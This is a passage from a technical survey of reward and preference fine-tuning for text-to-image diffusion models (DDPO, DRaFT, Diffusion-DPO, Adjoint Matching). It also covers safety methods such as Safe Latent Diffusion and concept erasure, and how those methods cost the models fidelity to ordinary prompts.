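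Their test of prompt fidelity used 45 animals and three activities, as in "a dolphin riding a bike". A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The pictures came to match their prompts much better, and this carried over to new animals and to a new activity, taking an exam. The original model had never succeeded at the dolphin on a bike. Trained on that prompt alone, it would probably never have improved, because there would have been no higher-reward pictures to reinforce. It learned from the prompts on which it sometimes succeeded. The discouraging calculation for a model that almost never draws three cups therefore applies to each prompt separately, and a real network can do better because what it learns from one prompt can help with others. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the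 reward was not directly based on style.

### A penalty that can be computed

DDPO has no KL penalty, and Black and colleagues left over-optimisation to later work. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed much the same policy gradient independently and added the penalty. What one would like to penalise is a change in the distribution of finished pictures, but that again needs the unknown $p_\theta(x_0|c)$. Fan and colleagues proved that the sum of the changes at each step is never smaller:

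$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0|c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

Each term on the right is easy to calculate because both distributions are Gaussian with the same spread, so the divergence is $\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$. If the two models' means differ by 0.02 in one coordinate and $\sigma_t$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.0004/0.02 = 0.02 for that step, and 50 such steps add up to 1. This penalty is stricter than necessary, because a model that reached exactly the same pictures by different paths would still be penalized.

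Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward's scores. They first trained on one prompt at a time, such as "Four wolves in the park", and compared the results with those of reward-weighted training, which used the same number of pictures (20,000) and had its own KL penalty. Eight raters preferred the reinforcement-learning results for both prompt fidelity and quality. For the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. After training, it drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Without the KL penalty, a model trained to draw a green rabbit produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

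Training on many prompts at once was harder and gave smaller gains. The ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 with 104 prompts from a collection of photo captions, and from 0.13 to 0.58 with 183 prompts from a set of difficult cases. A separate aesthetic score barely changed. ImageReward was also the reward model used in training, and the scores were measured on the training prompts, so these results show only that the optimisation worked and did not ruin the pictures. The human comparison is better evidence, but it covers only four prompts.

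### Sending the reward's gradient backwards

Policy gradients use only the reward's value, so they discard information when the reward is itself a neural network. ImageReward and HPS v2 are differentiable, so a training program can compute how an image's score would change if any pixel became slightly brighter. Because each denoising step is also differentiable, the program can backpropagate from the score through the sampler to the denoiser's weights. This calculates a direction of improvement directly, whereas DDPO estimates one from random variations.

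A picture changes smoothly with the model's weights, so training can follow the gradient of its reward score. Language models have no direct equivalent because they pick each token from a list. A tiny change in the weights alters a token's probability but usually not which token is picked, so the text's score has no gradient to follow. Replacing the tokens with weighted mixtures of tokens can provide one, but then the reward model has to score something that is not text.

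ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, was the first of these methods for image models. It runs the sampler to a random late step, predicts the clean image directly from there, and scores that prediction. The gradient passes back through only this final prediction. This works because the predicted image is already sharp late in generation, whereas early predictions are blurry and the reward model was not trained to score blurry images.

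Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, instead finished the picture and then sent the gradient back through all 50 steps, a method they call DRaFT. In a similar project, *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that storing every intermediate result would take about a terabyte of GPU memory. Both groups reduced memory use with two standard techniques. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, here about 800,000 numbers instead of 800 million, which halves the memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest when needed, which brought the total down to 15 gigabytes.

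The second difficulty is that gradients can grow as they are propagated back through the denoising steps. If each step magnified a small change by a factor of 1.2, the first of 50 steps would influence the result about 7,600 times as strongly as the last. Clark and colleagues observed this growth and found that stopping the backpropagation early worked better. DRaFT-1 sends the gradient through the last step only. DRaFT-LV adds a little noise to the finished picture twice, denoises it again each time, and combines the gradients. This about doubles the learning speed for roughly 10% more computation.

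They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10,000 updates, mostly on HPS v2, and measured the HPS v2 score on separate test prompts:

| Model | HPS v2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untuned | 0.270 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Base 0.9, untuned | 0.277 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT, last 5 steps | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |
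| DRaFT-LV, trained on PickScore instead | 0.287 |

The last row matters most for judging the others. A model trained on PickScore, which measures roughly the same thing as HPS v2, gained 0.017 on HPS v2, about a fifth of the 0.084 gained by training on HPS v2 itself. Some of the extra gain may be legitimate, since the two reward models come from different people's choices, but much of it is probably specific to the scorer. The tuned models also tended to draw elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple one, and after long training on the aesthetic score they produced nearly the same picture every time. Sometimes the models followed prompts more closely as their style improved. A model trained on a mixture of rewards almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time.

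Training only the last denoising step can change what a picture shows because the denoiser uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues used the tuned weights for only the last few steps, the images changed little. It took at least 10 to 20 steps with the tuned weights to make a substantial difference.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that full backpropagation made their model collapse within two passes over the training prompts, so that it drew the same image whatever the prompt. Their method, AlignProp, therefore backpropagates through a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, for each update. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and HPS v2, it scored 3.30 (on a scale ten times that of the table above), compared with 3.14 for a fixed 10 steps and 2.91 for one step. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, had found one step slightly better than ten. The two groups' different training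 settings may account for the disagreement. A later comparison by researchers at Meta also got slightly higher HPS v2 scores from one step than from 40.

AlignProp has better evidence from human raters. In tests with 500 responses each, raters preferred its picture quality 79% of the time against the original model, 71% against ReFL and 82% against DDPO. They preferred it for prompt fidelity 64% to 66% of the time. AlignProp reached a given HPS v2 score in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same four GPUs. Clark and colleagues report that their fastest version maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

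### Diffusion-DPO

The methods described so far all need a reward model. In November 2023, Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, which adapts DPO to train image models without one. The ordinary DPO loss depends on $\log p_\theta(x|c)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)$ for the preferred picture $x^w$ and the rejected picture $x^l$. These probabilities are unknown for a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO replaces them with quantities that can be computed from the model.

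First, treat the whole path from noise to picture as the output, and penalise changes to the distribution of paths. As in DPOK, this costs at least as much as penalising changes to the finished pictures. The algebra behind DPO then goes through unchanged and gives

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T}|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}|c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T}|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}|c)}\right]\right)$$

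where $x_{0:T}$ is a complete path and the average is over the paths that could have produced each picture.

A path's probability is a product over steps, so its logarithm is a sum of $T$ terms, which can be estimated by picking one step at random and multiplying its term by $T$. The average over these random picks belongs inside the function $-\log\sigma$. Because that function curves upwards, moving the average outside cannot lower the loss, so training minimises an upper bound on the original loss.

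The preference data contain finished pictures and no paths, however, and working out which paths the model would have taken to a given picture is difficult. Wallace and colleagues approximate them by adding noise to the picture, exactly as in ordinary training. With that substitution, the average log-ratio for a step turns into a difference between two squared errors:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)} \;\longrightarrow\; -\omega_t\,d, \qquad d = \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

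Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that was added, and $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level, which in practice is a constant. The quantity $d$ is negative if the trained model predicts the noise better than the reference model does. Writing $d^w$ and $d^l$ for the two pictures, the final loss is

$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta T\omega_t\,(d^w - d^l)\big)\big]$$

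So the model becomes better at removing noise from pictures people preferred, relative to pictures they rejected.

Suppose a user preferred a picture with three red cups to one with two. Training adds noise to both pictures and compares the models' errors in predicting that noise. On the three-cup picture, the reference model's error is 0.152 and the trained model's is 0.150, so $d^w = -0.002$. On the two-cup picture, the errors are 0.160 and 0.161, so $d^l = 0.001$. The difference $d^w - d^l$ is −0.003. If $\beta T\omega_t$ is 200, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.6, which implies a 65% chance that a person prefers the three-cup picture. The loss is then 0.44, down from 0.69 at the start of training.

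The loss can fall even when the model gets worse at drawing both pictures, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. If the trained model's error rose by 0.001 on the three-cup picture and by 0.004 on the two-cup picture, the difference would still be −0.003 and the loss would still be 0.44. Similarly, DPO for text can make both answers less probable. A large $\beta$ limits this effect, because small differences in error are then enough to make the loss low.

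Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL on about 851,000 pairs from the second version of Pick-a-Pic. Raters preferred the tuned model to the original in 70% of comparisons on PartiPrompts, a standard set of prompts, and in about 65% on the HPS v2 prompts. The tuned model also beat a larger version of the original that uses a second network to refine details. Because people rather than reward models made these judgments, they are stronger evidence than most of the scores above. But the training pictures came from other models, so the training included no feedback on Stable Diffusion XL's own mistakes.

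Several variants address the limits of the data. D3PO applies the DPO comparison to the individual steps of generating pictures with the current model. Step-aware preference optimization compares alternative next images at each step, so it doesn't have to spread credit over the whole generation process. Diffusion-KTO replaces pairs with a like or dislike for each picture, which a company can collect from ordinary use. SPIN-Diffusion uses no human preferences and instead treats real captioned pictures as preferred and the model's own as rejected. This is a return to imitating the training data, so the results depend on the quality of those real pictures.

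Esser and colleagues also used Diffusion-DPO for Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024. They trained LoRA matrices for 4,000 updates on the base model with 2 billion parameters and 2,000 updates on the one with 8 billion, which was very light tuning compared with the months of pre-training. Raters compared the results on 128 prompts, with about three votes each, and preferred the tuned versions. Esser and colleagues also noted more attractive pictures and better spelling. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching, but its velocity predictions can be converted into noise predictions, so the Diffusion-DPO loss still applies.

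### The starting noise and Adjoint Matching

DPOK's penalty looks like the one used for language models, and one might expect it to lead to the same optimum, in which each picture's probability grows by the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, showed that in general it does not. Generation starts from random noise $x_T$, and training cannot change how often each starting noise occurs. It can only change what happens afterwards. The best it can do is therefore

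$$p^*(x_0|c) = \mathbb{E}_{x_T}\!\left[\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0|x_T,c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x_0)/\beta\big)}{Z(c,x_T)}\right]$$

The intended optimum has a single normalizing constant $Z(c)$ for each prompt. Here, each starting noise has its own constant $Z(c,x_T)$, equal to the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the pictures the reference model generates from that noise. A starting noise that often leads to good pictures has a large $Z$, so the probability of its good pictures increases less than it should.

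The reference model in the earlier example draws three cups 20% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct picture and $\beta = 0.5$, the intended optimum was 65%. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of starting noise, and the model draws three cups 40% of the time from the first and never from the second. The share rises to $0.4\times7.39/(0.4\times7.39+0.6)$, or 83%, for the first kind and stays at zero for the second, so the overall share is 42%.

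| How the picture depends on the starting noise | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20% | 65% |
| 40% correct from half the starts, none from the rest | 20% | 42% |
| Completely | 20% | 20% |

The last row describes a sampler that adds no fresh noise, which is how people normally run flow-matching models. Each start then leads to exactly one picture, and the KL-penalised formula has nothing left to reweight. (DRaFT and ReFL do change such models, but they follow the reward without this penalty, so no formula tells where they end up.)

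A language model doesn't have this problem, because it starts from a fixed prompt and the only randomness comes from sampling tokens, whose probabilities training can change.

The remedy is to make the first row of the table true during training. If the sampler adds enough fresh noise in the early steps, the finished picture becomes independent of the starting noise. For flow matching along a straight line, with $t=1$ at the noise end and $t=0$ at the image, the required amount is

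$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{2t}{1-t}$$

This is 18 at $t=0.9$, 2 at the midpoint and 0.22 at $t=0.1$. It is infinite at the start and falls to zero as the picture nears completion, which is why the method can scramble the start without leaving the result noisy. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this schedule "memoryless". The original sampler of Ho and colleagues already adds noise at the corresponding rate, but the faster samplers that replaced it usually add none. After training, the user can return to a sampler that adds no fresh noise and still get the intended distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, among schedules for this family of samplers, only the memoryless one allows this switch.

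Their training algorithm, Adjoint Matching, uses the reward's gradient but avoids differentiating through the model being trained. It generates a picture with the memoryless schedule, calculates how the reward changes with the finished picture, and carries that gradient back through the steps of the frozen reference model. This gives a vector $g_t$ at each step that points towards higher reward. The trained model then learns, by ordinary squared error, to match the target

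$$v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,g_t$$

where $v$ is the velocity in the direction from noise to image. Each training update thus resembles pre-training, with a corrected target in place of the original one.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested this at Meta on a flow-matching model trained on licensed pictures. They used 40,000 prompts, with ImageReward as the reward, and repeated the training three times. The table gives results without adding fresh noise during generation. Diversity measures how much pictures for the same prompt differ, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the reward, so a larger $\lambda$ corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

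| Method | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 31.4 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda=12{,}500$ | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint Matching slightly outscores DRaFT-1 at the higher setting and loses less of the base model's diversity, about a third compared with about half. Reaching the correct optimum doesn't guarantee varied pictures, because a strong reward also concentrates the intended distribution. Users of Adjoint Matching can set the trade-off between reward and diversity in advance with a number, $\lambda$, whereas users of DRaFT-1 have to stop training at the right moment. All these scores are computed automatically, so it is uncertain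 how much of the difference people would notice.

DPO did slightly worse than the untuned model in this study, although raters in another study had clearly preferred its results for Stable Diffusion XL. The two studies used different base models, training data and judges, so their conflicting results are better evidence of how sensitive DPO is to its set-up than of which method is best.

### Changing the picture instead of the model

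One can also use a reward without training the image model. The simplest way is to generate several pictures and pick the best, which works equally well for text. Reward guidance uses the reward earlier, while the picture is being generated. At each denoising step, the program predicts the finished picture, scores the prediction, and shifts the noisy image in the direction that would raise the score. Clark and colleagues point out that the early predictions are blurry and unlike anything the reward model was trained on. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues add that the exact distribution of the guided pictures is unknown.

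A third approach adjusts the starting noise. DOODL generates a picture, sends the reward's gradient back to the starting noise, changes the noise slightly, and repeats. It relies entirely on the influence of the starting noise, which Adjoint Matching removes. In the version that Clark and colleagues tested, 20 rounds made generation about 60 times slower. These methods suit a user who wants one very good picture or wants to switch rewards between prompts. A service that produces millions of pictures would need far less computation if it trained the model once.

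### What remained in use

All these approaches were still current in 2025 and 2026, though in different roles. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) lists DDPO, Diffusion-DPO and ReFL as the main ways to train on a reward or on preferences, but describes all three as resource-intensive and inflexible. The training-free methods it lists now optimise the prompt's representation as well as the starting noise.

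DDPO is now mostly used as a baseline. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for comparison, though memory limits the calculation there to two denoising steps. DDPO's treatment of denoising as a series of decisions has lasted better. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) analyses DDPO alongside GRPO, a newer policy-gradient method from language models. Flow-GRPO brought GRPO to flow-matching models in 2025. Adjoint Matching also has successors, such as *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), which derives versions of the Adjoint Matching loss for other noise schedules.

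Gradient-based training has spread to models that generate a picture in one or two steps, which leaves few steps to backpropagate through. For rewards without a usable gradient, Lamba and colleagues' LaSRO method trains a second network to predict the reward from latents, then uses that network's gradient to train the image model. Diffusion-DPO is still used in commercial development. Alibaba's developers used DPO for most of the preference training of Qwen-Image, released in 2025, because it takes little compute to run at scale, and used GRPO for a smaller final stage.

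## 2022 to 2026: removing unsafe content from the model

Developers train a chat model to recognise a dangerous request and decline it in words. A refusal is text, so RLHF or DPO can train it without modification. Lamba and colleagues say a safe image model should similarly "refuse or alter" harmful prompts, but a diffusion model on its own outputs only images and can't decline in words. Developers can put filters around the model, as OpenAI and Stability AI did in 2022, and systems that combine a chat model with image generation can decline in text. To make the image model itself safe, developers have to decide what it should draw in response to a harmful prompt.

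Recognising dangerous requests wouldn't be enough, because harmless prompts can produce explicit pictures. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, with prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body". A classifier found explicit nudity in 35% of the pictures on average and in over 75% for Japan. The training data had the same skew. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the countries. The researchers also collected 4,703 real user prompts, some of which look innocent, that can lead to inappropriate pictures. This collection, called I2P, became a standard test for the methods below.

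### Steering while the picture forms

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a safety term to classifier-free guidance and leaves the model's weights alone. At each step the denoiser runs a third time, with a list of unwanted concepts $u$ ("hate, harassment, violence" and so on) in place of the prompt. The guided noise is then

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,u) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

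where $s$ is the guidance scale, equal to $1+w$ in the earlier notation. The factor $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1 and takes a separate value for each number in the latent. It is zero unless the prediction for the prompt, minus the prediction for the unwanted concepts, falls below a small threshold. The rest of the picture should therefore change little.

Suppose the denoiser predicts noise of 0.10 for one number in the latent without a prompt, 0.30 with the prompt and 0.40 with the unwanted concepts. At $s=7.5$, ordinary guidance gives $0.10 + 7.5\times0.20 = 1.60$. The difference between prompt and concepts is −0.10, which is below the threshold, and at the recommended settings $\mu$ reaches its cap of 1. SLD then gives $0.10 + 7.5\times(0.20-0.30) = -0.65$, which reverses the prompt's effect rather than just cancelling it. Schramowski and colleagues leave the safety term out of the first few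 steps to keep the original picture's layout.

One list for every kind of harm sounds like the cautious choice, but it weakens the protection. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, ran SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different lists and measured how many pictures were still harmful:

| Concepts that SLD steers away from | Harmful, sexual prompts | Harmful, violent prompts |
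|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

The directions away from different harms partly oppose one another, so combining them weakens the effect considerably. For sexual prompts, steering away from the full list of categories left 48.8% of pictures harmful, compared with 3.2% for the sexual category alone. Steering away from hate made sexual pictures slightly more common. For violent prompts, steering away from any one category reduced harmful pictures at least somewhat, but the full list still left twice as many as "violence" alone. Xiang and colleagues instead check at each step which category's direction is closest to the prompt's, and steer away from that category only. They report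 harmful rates up to 15.4% lower than with existing methods.

SLD also applies the same settings to every picture. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a small network to choose the strength of the correction as the picture develops. The image model stays frozen. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the controller acts at every fifth of the 50 steps. It receives summary statistics of the latent and the predicted noise, along with an estimate of how unsafe the finished picture would be, and picks a strength $a$ between 0 and 1. The noise prediction becomes

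$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{guided}} - \kappa\,a\,d$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed scale. The correction $d$ is nonzero only where the prompt and the unsafe concept push the prediction in the same direction, and it is never larger than the prompt's own push. In the example above, the prompt pushes by 0.20 and the unsafe concept by 0.30, so $d$ is 0.20. With $\kappa = 7.5$ and $a=1$, the result is $1.60 - 1.50 = 0.10$, which is the prediction without any prompt. At that setting the method removes the prompt's influence on this number but, unlike SLD, doesn't reverse it.

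The controller is rewarded whenever the estimated danger drops from one check to the next, and penalized for strong corrections and for moving the latent far from its original course. A final reward depends on the finished picture's safety, attractiveness and match with the prompt. The intermediate rewards reduce the credit-assignment problem in DDPO, which rewards only the finished picture. Without the intermediate rewards, the share of inappropriate pictures rose from 19% to 31%.

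That 19% comes from Han and Lee's ablation, while their main comparison gives 21% for the same model and prompts. The unmodified model produced 41%. SAFREE, an earlier method that needs no training, also got 21%, so the learned controller has little or no advantage on ordinary prompts. The controller did better than SAFREE on prompts that the researchers had altered to get past safeguards (17% against 20%, and 19% against 23% with Stable Diffusion 3). The two detectors that scored the main results also supplied the training signal, although Han and Lee ran a further check with a third. They measured the loss of picture quality and prompt fidelity with FID and CLIP similarity, which can miss wrong counts and colours.

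Another approach is to repair the picture after it is generated. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a multimodal model to read a prompt and its picture, write an assessment, and either accept the picture or edit it. The model then assesses the edited version in the same way. To create the training data, GPT-4o judged pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and revised the prompts of unsafe ones, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 then used to generate replacements. The dataset contains 27,253 examples with up to four rounds each.

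With Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeEditor raised the share of safe pictures from 85.3% to 94.4%, while CLIP similarity to the prompt fell from 33.6 to 32.6. PromptGuard, which changes the prompt before the picture is generated, reached 96.9% but lowered CLIP similarity to 25.1. Zhang and colleagues also present editing as a remedy for over-refusal, the familiar tendency of chat models to decline harmless requests. On a set made up mostly of harmless prompts that look dangerous, four filters wrongly rejected between 0.8% and 31.4% of safe pictures, and SafeEditor only 0.13%. The comparison favors SafeEditor because it counts an error only when SafeEditor still rejects a safe picture after three edits, not when it edits one needlessly. GPT-4o, which judged whether the pictures were safe, had also supplied the labels used to train SafeEditor.

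### Training the concept out

Guidance and editing run alongside the model, so they protect only people who keep them switched on. For models with public weights, researchers wanted a change in the weights themselves. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method on which much later work on concept erasure builds. To erase a concept $c$, they aim for the distribution

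$$p_\theta(x) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

The model becomes less likely to generate pictures that a classifier would confidently label with the concept, and $\eta$ sets how much less likely. At $\eta=1$, a picture with a 0.9 probability of showing the concept becomes nine times less likely, relative to a picture with a probability of 0.1, than it was before. The formula is the same as for classifier-free guidance, but with the sign of the exponent reversed.

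As in classifier-free guidance, the slopes of the log-probabilities correspond to noise predictions, so the desired prediction is

$$\epsilon^*(x_t,c) = \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,c) - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\big]$$

Training then minimises the ordinary squared error between the model's prediction and this target:

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon^*(x_t,c)\rVert^2\big]$$

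If the frozen original model predicts 0.10 without the concept and 0.30 with it, the training target at $\eta=1$ is $0.10-(0.30-0.10)=-0.10$. After training, naming the concept in a prompt pushes the image away from the concept by the same amount that it previously pushed the image towards it.

The method needs no photographs of the concept it erases. The model being edited generates partly finished images from the concept's name, and the frozen copy supplies both predictions. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 updates, using one image per update. By comparison, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. That model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, down from 796 for version 1.4.

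The choice of weights to train determines how far the erasure spreads. Cross-attention layers connect the picture to the words of the prompt, so training only these (ESD-x) removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles mostly intact. Training the other layers (ESD-u) removes a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. This suits nudity, which can appear unprompted, but when used on Van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

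*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESD reduced detections of exposed body parts on I2P from 851 to 105 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could circumvent ESD's erasure, even with access to the weights, but later researchers showed that erasure can be defeated.

ESD's target also steers the model away from the concept without specifying a replacement. *All but One* (2023) argued that ESD therefore tends to turn the erased concept into something unrelated and disturbs images of other things. Raising $\eta$ sharpens the trade-off between erasing the concept and preserving other images. *Obliviate* (2026) found that, in image models that generate token by token, stronger negative guidance generally erased more but worsened FID, sharply so in one of the three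 models. Some newer work drops the fixed target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), for example, erases concepts from flow-matching models by optimising a reward.

### Giving the model something else to draw

Another group of methods supplies the replacement explicitly. They freeze the denoiser and retrain the text encoder so that an unsafe prompt produces nearly the same vector as a safe one, and the denoiser then draws the safe scene. Safe-CLIP pairs each unsafe prompt with a safe counterpart written for it. SafeR-CLIP picks a safe prompt whose vector is already close. AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts and steers them towards neutral pictures. DES, a method from 2025, moves unsafe prompts towards a distant safe target and also neutralises the word "nudity" itself. As Yousaf and colleagues set out, its safety loss for an unsafe prompt $p_u$ with target vector $v$ is

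$$L_{\text{safe}} = \big[1-\cos(T_\theta(p_u),\,v)\big] + \big[1-\cos(T_\theta(\text{"nudity"}),\,e_0)\big]$$

where $T_\theta$ is the text encoder and $e_0$ is a neutral vector. For harmless prompts, a further term keeps each vector close to the one the original encoder gave.

SafetyDPO, a 2024 method later renamed AlignGuard, comes closest to the way developers train chat models. Its developers generated pairs of harmful and safe pictures and used DPO to train the model to prefer the safe one. They trained separate LoRA matrices for different kinds of harm and then merged them. A language model trained with DPO can learn to prefer a refusal, but in SafetyDPO the preferred output is still a picture, which someone has to choose.

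Preference training makes harmful pictures rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Yousaf and colleagues tested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with five sets of unsafe prompts, most of which were designed to get past safeguards, and 36.5% of attempts still produced unsafe pictures. One test of one model can't show whether the objective or the training data caused these failures.

### The cost that FID does not register

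Researchers have usually used FID and CLIPScore to check whether safety training damages ordinary pictures. DES appears to do little damage by those measures. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 it improves FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and lowers CLIPScore only from 26.5 to 25.5. Yousaf and colleagues also ran TIFA, which uses questions to check the image for each element of a prompt, and the score fell from 76.3 to 71.6. SAGE in the table below is their own method, and the unsafe share is an average over the same five kinds of prompt set.

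| Method | What it changes | Unsafe | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| SLD | Guidance | 59.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| RECE | Denoiser | 18.1% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 2.5% | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 |
| MACE | Denoiser | 7.4% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 38.1% | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | Text encoder | 35.1% | 32.31 | 22.4 | 60.7 |
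| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
| DES | Text encoder | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

The table supports a narrower criticism than the paper's title suggests. CLIPScore ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between SLD and DES, so it does reflect the decline in prompt-following, but a one-point drop makes that decline look negligible. FID, which ignores the prompt, is more misleading, since it improved for DES while the model got worse at following prompts.

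CLIPScore also fails to show which content was damaged most. Using DES to block sexual content lowered TIFA scores most on questions about food, from 84.1 to 71.1, but by only 1.2 points on spatial relations. CLIPScore stayed at about 0.30 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in every category.

Yousaf and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call semantic collapse, in which safety training crowds the vectors of harmless prompts together and changes which prompts are neighbours. They measure the crowding with the spread of the vectors $z_i$ around their mean $\bar z$:

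$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i - \bar z\rVert^2$$

where $B$ is the number of prompts. DES reduced the spread to 0.80 of its original value, and AdvUnlearn, which lost more on TIFA, reduced it to about 0.72. For the neighbours, they compare each prompt's nearest prompts before and after training and divide the number found in both lists by the number found in either. If a prompt keeps three of its five neighbours, the two lists contain seven different prompts and the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. DES averaged 0.52, which corresponds to keeping roughly two-thirds of the neighbours.

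The usual safeguard for harmless prompts doesn't prevent this, because it checks each vector separately. Suppose the vectors for "two red cups" and "three red cups" are 10 degrees apart. If training moves each one 5 degrees towards the other, they coincide and no longer distinguish two cups from three. The penalty for each move is only $1-\cos 5^\circ \approx 0.004$.

Within DES, the categories whose vectors had contracted most also lost most on TIFA. The loss had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. These correlations are strong, but they cover only eleven categories, and an extreme case such as food can influence them heavily. The explanation also cannot cover every method, because MACE lost almost 14 points even though it changes the denoiser and not the text encoder.

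The repair is better evidence for the proposed cause. SAGE adds two terms to DES's training. One penalises the encoder if the spread falls below its original value:

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\; S_{\mathrm{ref}} - S_\theta)$$

The other rewards it for preserving the relative similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. Preserving all the old similarities could also restore links between harmless prompts and nudity, so the training shifts each vector in the direction of "nudity" before comparing similarities. In a smaller test without this shift, the unsafe share rose from 1.1% to 4.3%.

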